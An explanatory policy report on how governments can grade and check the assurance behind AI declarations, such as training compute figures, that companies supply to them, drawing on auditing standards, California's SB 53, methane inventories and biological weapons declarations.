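# Levels of assurance a government can attach to AI declarations supplied by companies

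## What states would declare, and how auditors grade assurance

An AI declaration is a statement of fact about AI development that one state gives another. A government might make one to show that it is keeping an agreement, or to reassure a rival that suspects a secret project. Private companies hold most of the facts, because they train the largest models and keep the records. The government therefore depends on companies for the information, and has to decide how thoroughly to check it before passing it on.

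Accountants have long dealt with a similar problem. Managers prepare a company's figures, an auditor examines them, and investors and banks have to rely on them. Auditors use the term "assurance" for the extra confidence a reader can place in someone else's statement because a third person has tested it. Their professional standards grade assurance, set out what a checker must do for each grade, and restrict the wording of the checker's report. Governments could adapt that system for AI declarations.

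The most likely subject of a declaration is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that rules would ideally ban dangerous development itself, but that people don't yet understand the dangers of AI systems well enough for that to work. As a proxy, it proposes checking that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on security devices for AI chips, also mentions the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and whether developers used particular types of data. States could also declare who owns which data centres, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats as one of the less sensitive things to disclose.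 An enemy might use such a list to pick military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk.

### From company to rival

Company staff report a figure to their own government, which becomes the declaring state when it sends the figure to a rival state. The rival has reason to distrust what it receives.

A declaration passes from the company to the government and then to a rival state, with a gap at each step. The knowledge gap is between what happened in the data centre and what the government knows about it. Company staff may have miscounted, left something out or lied, and an official who forwards their figure in good faith passes on the error. The belief gap is between what the government knows and what the rival accepts. Officials may have watched a training run from start to finish and still have only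 their word to offer a foreign ministry.

Closing one of these gaps does not necessarily close the other. A government could send inspectors into company X and settle all its own doubts without making the rival any less suspicious. Or the rival could correctly accept that the officials are sincere, even though company X has fooled those officials, and both states would hold the same false belief. Checking at home narrows the belief gap only to the extent that the rival can see that the checking took place and regards the checker as honest. Audit standards deal mainly with the knowledge gap, but they also have some bearing on the belief gap, because their rules on independence and on the wording of reports exist for readers who never see the auditor's work.

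### One declaration, three kinds of claim

Suppose that a government sends a rival the following declaration about a company called X:

- (a) Company X trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
- (b) The model failed a stated dangerous-capability test.
- (c) Company X made no other run above 10^26 operations.

"Failed" in line (b) is the reassuring outcome. It means that the model could not do a dangerous task testers gave it. The lines look similar but require quite different evidence.

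Line (a) is a quantity with a true value, so an error in it has a size. Anyone with the right records can recalculate it by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip performed per second and the length of the run. For instance, 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would perform 3 × 10^26 operations in about 87 days. If the chips ran a tenth slower over those 87 days, the total would be a tenth lower. All of the evidence concerns one past event, and most of it should be in one company's systems.

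Line (b) is a test result, which depends not only on the model but also on which tasks the testers chose, how many attempts they allowed, what tools they gave the model and how hard they tried to draw out the capability. Another team might get a pass from the same model. Even if a checker confirms that company X ran the test and recorded the score correctly, the declaration may still mislead because the test was weak. But a checker can repeat a test as long as the model still exists, whereas nobody will repeat a training run of this size just to confirm a number.

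Line (c) claims that the declaration is complete, so a single hidden run would refute it. No single document can prove that there were no hidden runs, so a checker has to account for everything else that company X could have done with its own chips and any it could have borrowed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides this task into looking for undeclared uses of data centres that the state has declared and looking for data centres that it has not declared, which might stand alone or sit inside a known AI site.

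Technology does not remove this difficulty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that checks based on special chip hardware cannot detect activity in data centres without that hardware. The paper offers a partial substitute. If every publicly available model matches a training run that the hardware recorded, then no published model came from a secret run, and a large secret run is unlikely to have taken place. This inference is reasonable for companies that release the models they train, but much weaker for models that a company keeps for its own use, which are probably what a rival worries about most.

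### Parties, criteria and errors

The main standard for checking claims of this sort is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants around the world. It covers assurance on nearly anything other than past financial results. The framework published with it gives greenhouse gas statements, compliance with the law and the capacity of a facility as examples, and a count of training operations would fit among them. The standard is still in force. In January 2026, IAASB (2026) published narrow amendments to it on the use of outside experts, which apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to WPK, the German chamber of public accountants. Experts matter for AI declarations because few accountants could judge a training log or a dangerous-capability test unaided.

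Every assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here company X, answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner does the checking. The intended users are those the practitioner expects to use the result, here the rival and normally the declaring state as well. There may also be a separate measurer, who works out the figure, and an engaging party, who commissions the check. In many engagements the company fills both roles itself.

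The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), a national edition of the standard with its full guidance, includes an appendix on these roles. It states that the practitioner cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. A ministry that orders a check of company X, carries it out and then relies on the result breaks this rule twice, as engaging party and as intended user. The appendix also gives an example of a better arrangement, in which a government organisation writes a report on a private company's sustainability practices and a separate practitioner gives assurance on the report. If the report covered training compute instead, the company would still be the responsible party, the government would be the measurer, and the separate practitioner would check the government's report.

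Criteria are the benchmarks against which something is measured. IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. "Reliable" means that different practitioners in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent answers. All three lines of the example fall short as written. Line (a) needs to specify whether the count includes later fine-tuning, and whether it includes work that company X lost when a run crashed and had to restart. Line (b) needs the name of the test, the pass mark, the version of the model and the testing conditions. A statement such as "the model is not dangerous" would never qualify, because vague expectations are not suitable criteria. Line (c) needs a definition of a run. Otherwise, company X could train one model in two stages of 0.9 × 10^26 operations each and truthfully report nothing above the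 limit. It also needs dates, because "no other run" always refers to a period. Practitioners generally find it harder to obtain assurance about a period than about a single moment.

A misstatement is a difference between the declared information and what a proper measurement would give. It may be deliberate or accidental, and omissions count. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence decisions that users base on the information, so materiality depends on who the users are and what they need the information for. Suppose company X declares a figure of 3 × 10^26 when the true figure is 3.2 × 10^26. The error is immaterial to a rival that only wants to know roughly how far the company has got, but it is material if an agreement sets a ceiling of 3.1 × 10^26, because it hides a breach. For the same users and purpose, IAASB sets the same materiality however thorough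 the check is. A less thorough check accepts a greater chance of missing a material misstatement.

### Engagement risk

Auditors call that chance engagement risk, defined as the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. Engagement risk does not cover the opposite mistake of raising a false alarm over a correct figure.

The guidance in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition splits the risk into three components. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of the figure to material error before any controls are applied. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent the error or catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the practitioner's procedures also miss it. Textbooks often multiply the three. Suppose there is a one in five chance that company X's first count is materially wrong, its internal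 checks miss half of such errors, and the practitioner misses one in ten of the rest. The chance that a wrong figure goes out with a clean conclusion is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%. The standard treats these risks as matters of judgement that can't be measured precisely, so the numbers only illustrate how the components interact.

They do show how much the risk in a declaration between rivals depends on whether the company's management is honest. Internal controls protect against honest mistakes, but if the management of company X has decided to lie, they catch nothing, and only the practitioner's own work can detect the lie. The middle factor then rises from 0.5 to 1, which doubles the risk even before allowing for the effort a liar puts into concealment.

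### Attestation and direct engagements

The standard also sorts engagements by who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner measures, and the practitioner concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does both. A checker who tests company X's count of its own operations is doing an attestation engagement. A government institute that runs the dangerous-capability test on company X's model is doing a direct engagement, even if company X later signs a paper accepting responsibility for the result. Attestation has a separate meaning in computing, where a hardware attestation is a cryptographic statement that a chip produces about what it is or what it ran.

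IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2013), in which the board's staff explain its choices, recounts how the board tried to write one standard for both attestation and direct engagements and gave up. Public-sector auditors had complained that much of the draft did not suit direct engagements. Other respondents doubted whether practitioners can be independent when they produce the information themselves and perhaps help choose the criteria. The board wrote the final text for attestation only, but lets practitioners adapt it for direct engagements. The standard therefore offers comparatively little to a government that tests a model with its own staff, which is probably the most natural way to support line (b).

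### Reasonable and limited assurance

The IAASB recognises two levels of assurance. Under reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces engagement risk to "an acceptably low level" in the circumstances and states an opinion in positive form. For line (a), the opinion might read, "In our opinion, the figure of 3 × 10^26 operations is fairly stated." Reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test selectively, controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

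Under limited assurance, the practitioner also reduces the risk to an acceptable level, but that level is higher than under reasonable assurance. The conclusion is worded negatively. In sample wording from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, the practitioner states that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement. The statement covers only what the practitioner came across, so how much reassurance it gives depends on how hard the practitioner looked.

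Limited assurance must at least be meaningful, which IAASB defines as likely to raise the users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". It can range from that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so two limited-assurance conclusions with identical wording can rest on very different amounts of work. For that reason, the practitioner must summarise the procedures in the report and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

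The two levels differ in the kind of work as well as the amount. According to the guidance in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, a practitioner giving limited assurance may rely more on questions to staff and on broad comparisons, examine fewer items, and seek little or no evidence from outside the company. For limited assurance, it may be enough to see that electricity use at company X's data centre rose during the months of the run. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would have to predict the consumption closely enough to notice if a material part of the compute were missing from the declared figure. At either level, a practitioner who finds signs of a material misstatement has to investigate further. Under limited assurance, this means carrying out more procedures until the practitioner can dismiss or confirm the suspicion.

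ICAEW also warns that light checks rely on support that some figures lack. They work tolerably well on a listed company's half-year accounts, because the auditor already knows the business from the annual audit and double-entry bookkeeping ties the numbers to one another. A carbon footprint that one employee has worked out on a spreadsheet has no such support, and the auditor may learn very little by comparing it with past trends. Training compute looks more like the carbon footprint, because it has no long series of earlier figures for comparison and no established bookkeeping that would make a false entry in one place show up in another.

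When information has several parts, the practitioner may give a separate conclusion on each, at different levels. A government could thus have reasonable assurance on the compute figure in line (a), limited assurance on the test result in line (b) and none on line (c), provided that it states the level for each line. A practitioner who sets out to give reasonable assurance but cannot get the evidence may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. Otherwise, claims that could not be properly checked would end up with the lower grade.

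Under the standard, limited assurance may also be worthless to users when a wrong conclusion would do them enough harm. They would then need a reasonable assurance engagement. The board was presumably thinking of investors and regulators, who have much less at stake than a state deciding whether a rival has broken a limit on AI development.

### Two services that give no assurance

Accountants also do useful work on figures without vouching for them, under separate standards. In one such service, compilation, a practitioner helps managers prepare and present information without obtaining any assurance on it. *International Standard on Related Services 4410 (Revised)*, or ISRS 4410, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), covers compilations of financial information, but practitioners may adapt it to other kinds, such as greenhouse gas statements and statistical returns. The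 practitioner does not have to verify that what managers supply is accurate or complete, and must state this plainly in the report.

Even in a compilation, the practitioner must understand the business well enough to do the job, read the finished product with that understanding, and ask for corrections if the records seem incomplete or wrong. If managers refuse to amend information that is materially misstated or otherwise misleading, the practitioner must withdraw. An official working to this standard who noticed that company X had written 3 × 10^26 in its summary and 3 × 10^25 in an annex could not send both numbers abroad without asking the company for a correction.

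The other service is agreed-upon procedures, the subject of IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020). The practitioner and the engaging party agree in advance on exact procedures. The practitioner carries them out and reports the factual results, and the users draw their own conclusions. For line (a), the practitioner might obtain the log of chip use for the run, recalculate the total number of operations, compare it with the declared figure, and report any difference above 5%. Findings must be objective enough that other practitioners following the same steps could expect equivalent results. The standard's examples include checking passenger numbers reported to an aviation authority and watching the destruction of counterfeit goods.

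This service is attractive to states that distrust each other. Intended users may take part in agreeing the procedures, so a rival could help write the list and would not have to rely on anyone's opinion. But the practitioner takes no position on whether the procedures were the right ones, and must state in the report that further procedures might have revealed other matters. The accountants' international code of ethics does not require independence for such work, although national law or a contract may. A rival would also still have to trust that someone had carried out the steps as described and that the log was genuine.

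The IAASB also warns practitioners against words that overstate the work they have done. In an agreed-upon procedures report, "we certify", "we verify", "audit" and "review" may all mislead, though diplomats use such words freely when they draft declarations.

### Four levels for AI declarations

A government has four broad options, ranging from copying a company's figure to establishing it from outside evidence. The table pairs each with the closest service in the audit standards.

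| Level | What happens to the company's claim | Nearest audit service | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through reporting | The government forwards the claim without checking it | Compilation, in IFAC's ISRS 4410, which asks for slightly more | The company's claim, with no assurance |
| Documentary review | Officials check the company's papers for completeness, consistency and plausibility, and gather no evidence of their own at the company | No exact match; closest to agreed-upon procedures, in IAASB's ISRS 4400, if officials report only facts | An account of what officials found in the papers, with no assurance |
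| Limited assurance | A checker tests enough to support a negative conclusion and accepts a higher risk of error | Limited assurance, in IAASB's ISAE 3000 | Nothing found suggests a material misstatement |
| Independently verified attestation | A checker independent of the company reaches a positive conclusion from evidence gathered directly | Reasonable assurance, in IAASB's ISAE 3000, with stricter demands on evidence | The claim is correct in all material respects |

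This scale matches the auditing standards only loosely in several places. The standards have only two levels of assurance, so an auditor would not call half of this scale assurance. Respondents to the draft of ISAE 3000 asked for clearer grades, such as "high" and "moderate". According to IAASB staff, the board refused because neither it nor practitioners could say precisely how much assurance an engagement gives across such varied subjects. Finer scales exist for AI, such as the four AI Assurance Levels that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes for audits of developers.

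The term "documentary review" can mislead. To an accountant, a review is a limited assurance engagement, and the IAASB tells practitioners to avoid the word in reports that give no assurance. Officials do useful work when they read company X's papers and find them plausible, but a foreign reader with audit training could easily take "reviewed by the government" to mean that the government had given limited assurance.

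At the top of the scale, an engagement could meet the ISAE 3000 standard for reasonable assurance and still fall short of independently verified attestation, because the practitioner had worked from company X's own logs. ISAE 3000 ranks evidence that the practitioner obtains directly, and evidence from outside the company, as generally more reliable, but it requires neither. It also lets practitioners accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. That is sensible for an ordinary company and its auditor, but a rival starts by suspecting that somebody has doctored the records. The term "attestation" can also mislead, because the standard calls an engagement "direct" when the practitioner measures the compute personally.

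Finally, ISAE 3000 assumes that practitioners follow a professional code of ethics and work within a firm's system of quality control, or meet other requirements at least as demanding. Some public audit offices could meet that test, but a newly formed AI unit in a ministry might struggle to. Governments do have one advantage over private auditors, who have to negotiate for access. According to the guidance in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, legislation can give a public-sector practitioner the power to see a company's records, and the duty to report to a minister or the legislature if the company tries to limit the work. But the same government is also making the declaration, and no audit standard provides for a practitioner who answers to one side of an international rivalry.

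## Forwarding a company's figures unchecked

In pass-through reporting, a government forwards a company's claim to a rival government without testing it. The forwarding government needs no inspectors and no right to enter data centres, so reporting could begin soon after an agreement is signed. The rival learns what the company reported, provided that officials copied it accurately.

### From the filing to the declaration

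For line (a) of the example declaration, an employee of company X first adds up the operations in the training run and enters 3 × 10^26 on a form, which a manager signs. Officials then put the filing into the agreement's format. They convert units, round figures and send back incomplete forms. If the agreement requires a national total, they add up the filings of several companies. They remove anything that would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker, and the foreign ministry sends the rest.

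Adding up the companies' figures can produce a wrong total even when each figure is correct. Suppose companies X, Y and Z report 3 × 10^26, 2 × 10^26 and 1 × 10^26 operations, and the government declares a total of 6 × 10^26. That total is too high if Y and Z trained a model together and both counted it, and too low if a fourth company never filed. The rival can't detect either mistake from the total alone.

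Adding companies' figures together also makes them harder for a rival to check. A rival whose intelligence service has a fair idea of how many chips company X owns could judge whether 3 × 10^26 is plausible, but it can do much less with a national total. Redaction has a similar effect if it removes the dates of a run or the type of chip. Unchecked figures are therefore more useful to a rival when the government keeps them separate and marks every redaction.

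### California's SB 53

A California law gives an idea of what AI companies might file. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

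A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm ZwillGen, the framework describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from attackers and governs itself. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and whether outside evaluators took part. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe the kind of material it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

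Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* requires large developers to send this office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that they use internally, by default every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The act exempts these incident reports from the California Public Records Act, according to the digest in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, so the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

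These filings would supply little of the example declaration. SB 53 does not require developers to report how much compute they used, although the European Union's documentation rules do. Each company works out for itself whether it has crossed 10^26 operations. The published risk assessments could support line (b), on the dangerous-capability test. But nothing in the act would support line (c), because companies don't have to list their training runs. A company that trains a model and keeps it for its own use publishes no report on it. The model appears only in the confidential summaries, and only if the company has assessed it.

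The act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. For the smallest company in that group, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A false compute figure might not be penalized unless it amounted to a statement about catastrophic risk.

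State officials can check whether a company has published its documents and filed on time. They can compare the public framework with the confidential summaries, and compare both with incident reports, which members of the public may also submit. Officials may also learn of safety violations from company employees, who gain new protection under the act when they report them, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill (2025). But the act does not give the Office of Emergency Services power to enter a company, question its engineers or test its models. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement.

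### How California is carrying out the law

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines the choices California now faces. It describes the state's law, SB 53, as a way out of a dilemma. If lawmakers act before they understand the risks, they may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, the public may be harmed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims.

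California's arrangements for relying on companies' declarations are further along than its arrangements for checking them. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues wrote that the state "will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also treat some basic questions as choices to make at the start of implementation, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. They still consider the law a critical first step and report that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

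After finishing their work on the study, one author joined the AI company Anthropic, another joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group joined OpenAI. Such job changes are common in a small field, but a suspicious foreign reader would probably notice that people move between the companies and the office that receives their filings.

"Trust but verify" is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous in arms control talks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote before the legislature passed SB 53, first outlined California's version of this approach. Critics of SB 53 have also used the report against it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and its example of tobacco companies,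 which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. The advocacy group and the Carnegie authors both want independent verification, and differ mainly on how much a disclosure law is worth until that verification is in place.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Companies also report on themselves through an international scheme. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and drew up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run the reporting since launching it in February 2025. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, companies answer questions based on the code's 11 actions, on subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The OECD publishes the answers.

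Participation in the OECD's reporting system is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that pledged to join the first round. The OECD lists participants on its website but stresses that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The first round produced 25 reports. On 4 May 2026, still only 25 organisations had published reports, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process* page.

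Later that month, the OECD (2026) announced a second version with a simpler process, which it hopes will attract small and medium-sized firms. It invited organisations to update their reports every year. The OECD's next analysis would include answers submitted by 1 September 2026.

More participants would make the scheme a better survey of how companies manage risk, but not much more useful to a rival. The questions concern policies and practices, so most of the answers, unlike line (a), have no true value that someone could later measure. A statement such as "we assess our models for dangerous capabilities before release" is hard to prove false. Companies also publish their answers directly on an international website, so no government passes them on or takes responsibility for them.

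### How large a hidden error can be

Nobody has published a comparison of declared and independently measured training compute on a national scale, but a similar comparison has been well studied for methane, a greenhouse gas that escapes from oil and gas wells. For many years the United States declared its methane emissions to other countries in a national inventory, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compiled largely from information about private companies' equipment. Scientists have since measured the gas in the air.

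*US EPA Greenhouse Gas Data on Petroleum and Natural Gas Systems* (Weitz and Bogle, 2024), a set of training slides, explains how the agency estimates total methane emissions from oil and gas. Staff multiply the amount of equipment in the country, such as miles of cast-iron pipeline, by an emission factor, the average amount of methane each unit releases. Many of the counts and factors come from a programme in which companies report their own emissions. The EPA's *Methane Emissions Data* calls this programme "one of the primary inputs" to the oil and gas estimate. The programme covers only about half of the onshore wells, because small operations generally don't have to report. Other factors come from academic field studies, and for some emission sources the agency still relies on research from 1996.

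The inventory therefore relies only partly on company data, and it gets more scrutiny than it would under pass-through reporting. The EPA runs thousands of electronic checks on company reports and reviews some by hand. Experts, the public and the United Nations climate body then review the inventory itself.

Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, tested the declared total for 2015. They scaled up field measurements from oil and gas facilities to the whole country. Researchers had made these measurements mostly from downwind and with little or no warning to the operators. The team checked its results against estimates from aircraft and other atmospheric measurements over nine areas that account for about 30% of US gas production. The two methods differed by 11% in total, within the margin of error.

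Their national estimate was 13 million tonnes of methane a year, about 60% higher than the 8.1 million declared in the EPA inventory. Most of the gap came from production sites, where they estimated 7.6 million tonnes and the EPA 3.5 million. Uncertainty could not explain the difference, because even the low end of their range lay about 20% above the high end of the EPA's.

Alvarez and colleagues think the inventory missed malfunctioning equipment. At any moment, a small share of sites releases a large share of the methane, often through the hatches and vents of storage tanks. If the engineers who calculate an average factor rarely measure such sites, the factor will be too low, and every company that applies it correctly will get the wrong answer. The team also rebuilt the production estimate using newer measurements of individual components, and the total came within about 10% of the EPA's,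 so better data in the same method would have left most of the error in place.

The need for access may also have biased on-site measurements. Researchers usually need an operator's permission to measure equipment on site, and operators with cleaner sites are more likely to agree. Workers may take more care when they know a measurement team is coming. Alvarez and colleagues could not determine the size of this bias, which is one reason they relied on downwind measurements.

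Later studies have found similar results. *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) used 32 flights in 2023 over areas that supply 70% of onshore production. It attributed about 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year to oil and gas in those areas, roughly five times the EPA's figure for them. That ratio exaggerates the national error, because the EPA assigns most of the emissions it estimates to places the aircraft did not cover. The EPA's estimate for the entire onshore industry in the 48 contiguous states was about 7.7 million tonnes, about as much as the study found in the measured areas alone. The flights also took place only in daytime, and the EPA's estimates were for 2020.

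Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, used 2024 and 2025 observations from the methane satellite MethaneSAT and found that the EPA inventory was consistently too low at county level. According to Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field*, the agency's press office replied that the satellite data did not overlap in time with any methane figures the EPA had published. That is a fair objection for any one year, but it doesn't explain why studies since 2018 keep finding errors in the same direction. These studies are not all independent of one another, because the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, employed Alvarez and launched the satellite.

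If company X's figure were wrong by the same proportion as the 2015 inventory, the true figure behind a declared 3 × 10^26 operations would be about 4.8 × 10^26. Honest errors in training compute should usually be smaller, because methane leaks from many scattered sites, whereas a training run takes place in a few data centres that log what their chips do. But a company could repeat the inventory's mistake by counting only the successful run and leaving out crashes, restarts and experiments. The methane researchers did not need to suppose that anyone had lied, but a company that set out to hide a run could leave out all of it, and pass-through reporting would not reveal the omission.

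### What an unchecked figure is still worth

Even an unchecked figure can be traced to the person who signed for it. If a manager at company X signs a declaration of 3 × 10^26 operations, the rival government knows whom to ask about it, and the company can't later deny having taken a position. This works only if the declaration names the company. If it says "The government understands that domestic developers have remained below the limit", the only identifiable source is a diplomat, who may know nothing about the matter.

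The signature can also expose the company to punishment. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, which is a more serious threat to a manager than SB 53's civil penalty is to a large company. Liability gives the rival some protection against a company that deceives its own government, but not if that government is complicit, because it decides whether to prosecute.

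A specific claim may be more useful years later than on the day the rival receives it. Company X's figure stays on file, and an employee's disclosure, documents released by court order, or training logs obtained by a spy could later show that it was false. The company would find it hard to explain away a signed number. Managers who know this have a reason to be careful, but it will not restrain those who expect the false figure to stay secret.

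Finally, a rival can compare figures over time, even if all of them are somewhat wrong. If company X always leaves out a third of its compute, its declared total will still double when its real total doubles. The comparison fails when the method changes. Weitz and Bogle list at least one change to the EPA's oil and gas methods or data for every year from 2013 to 2023, so a reader who combined totals from old editions of the inventory could mistake a new formula for a change in emissions. The comparison also fails if reporting stops, and the EPA has proposed to suspend most oil and gas companies' reporting until 2034. In February 2026 it postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports to 30 October and left the rest of the proposal for later.

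### Declarations about biology

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged unverified declarations for nearly 40 years. The convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans developing and possessing biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year as a "confidence-building measure", and they expanded the forms in 1991. Governments now report on high-containment laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, any offensive or defensive programme since 1946, and plants that make human vaccines. The vaccine form most resembles an AI declaration, because private companies own many of the plants.

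A small support unit in Geneva collects and distributes the returns, but it has no mandate to judge their accuracy. Each government decides whether its return is open to the public or only to other members of the treaty.

Until the 2020s, fewer than half of the system's members filed in any given year. A missing declaration is hard to interpret, because the government may be hiding a programme but is far more likely to lack the staff or the interest. The declarations also vary widely in quality. Some governments describe their laboratories in detail, while others tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" on form after form.

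The Soviet Union took part in the exchange of forms from the first round in 1987, but its returns did not mention that it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The exchange did not detect this violation, and other governments learned about it mainly from defectors. In 1992 Russia used its own return to acknowledge that an offensive programme had existed until that year.

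Other states could then measure Russia's later returns against that admission. The US State Department has complained for years in its arms control compliance reports that Russia's declarations don't adequately show that the old programme ended. Russia likewise pointed to alleged gaps in US and Ukrainian returns in 2022, when it accused the two countries of running illegal biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both denied. Other governments have used the returns more cooperatively. France in 2013, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg together in 2015, invited foreign experts to review how they carry out the treaty, and the experts could ask about the hosts' declarations.

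## Reviewing a company's documents

Officials review the documents from their desks, so the company does not have to admit visitors or repeat any work, and a small unit can cover many companies. This kind of review catches honest mistakes and careless lies, but it seldom catches a company that has prepared a consistent set of false documents.

### Steps of the review

Officials first check that the filing is complete. For line (a), this means that company X has filled in every field, attached the annexes, named the model and the dates, and explained how it arrived at 3 × 10^26 operations. Company X could still answer every question about one training run and never mention a second, so this check provides no assurance about line (c).

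Next, reviewers look for contradictions between the company's documents. Company X's compute annex might list 100,000 chips while its energy estimate assumes 60,000, or its risk report might describe tests on a version of the model that did not exist until a month later. Neither would prove bad faith, because different teams in a large company may write these documents without talking to each other.

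Officials recalculate the declared figure, compare it with other organisations' records, and send the company questions. If the company amends its filing in reply, officials must check the new version too.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

Officials can recalculate line (a) from the model or from the hardware. The European Commission (2025) gives a formula for each in its guidelines for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act. The calculation from the model is:

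6 × 5 × 10^11 parameters × 10^14 training tokens = 3 × 10^26 operations

Company X's model has 500 billion parameters. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually short words or parts of longer ones, that the model processes during training. The 100 trillion tokens include repeats, so a text the model processes four times counts four times. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

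This shortcut works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models instead use only some of their parameters for each token. If company X's model used a fifth of its parameters for each token, the correct result would be 6 × 10^25, a fifth of the declared figure. Officials therefore need the number of active parameters as well as the total.

The calculation from the hardware is:

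100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 40% utilisation × 87 days ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

Here, 10^15 is the theoretical peak speed of one chip in operations per second, close to the 989 trillion that the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The peak depends on the precision of the numbers, and an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts both kinds of operation equally, so an official who uses the wrong peak will get an estimate that is off by a factor of about two. The last term, 87 days, is about 7.5 million seconds.

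Utilisation is the share of their peak performance that the chips achieve on average. It falls short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because equipment breaks down. Utilisation is usually the least certain term in the calculation. At 30% utilisation, the same chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 87 days, and at 50% about 3.8 × 10^26, so a change of ten percentage points from 40% moves the result by a quarter. The Commission had to guess utilisation in its own worked examples. For one small model, it took the developer's published figure of 370,000 chip-hours, assumed 50% utilisation, and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

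### Why agreement proves little

If both calculations give 3 × 10^26, officials know that company X's arithmetic is sound, but not that the inputs are true, because company X supplied them all. Suppose the real run used 2 × 10^14 tokens and lasted 174 days, for a total of 6 × 10^26 operations. An employee who wants to hide half of the operations can halve the tokens in one calculation and the days in the other, and both will give 3 × 10^26.

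Even if the company is honest, the two calculations may not be independent. Engineers often measure utilisation by dividing the number of operations from the model formula by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed. If company X got its 40% that way, the hardware calculation already contains the model calculation and has to give the same answer. Officials should ask how the company measured utilisation, and whether it has readings from the chips themselves.

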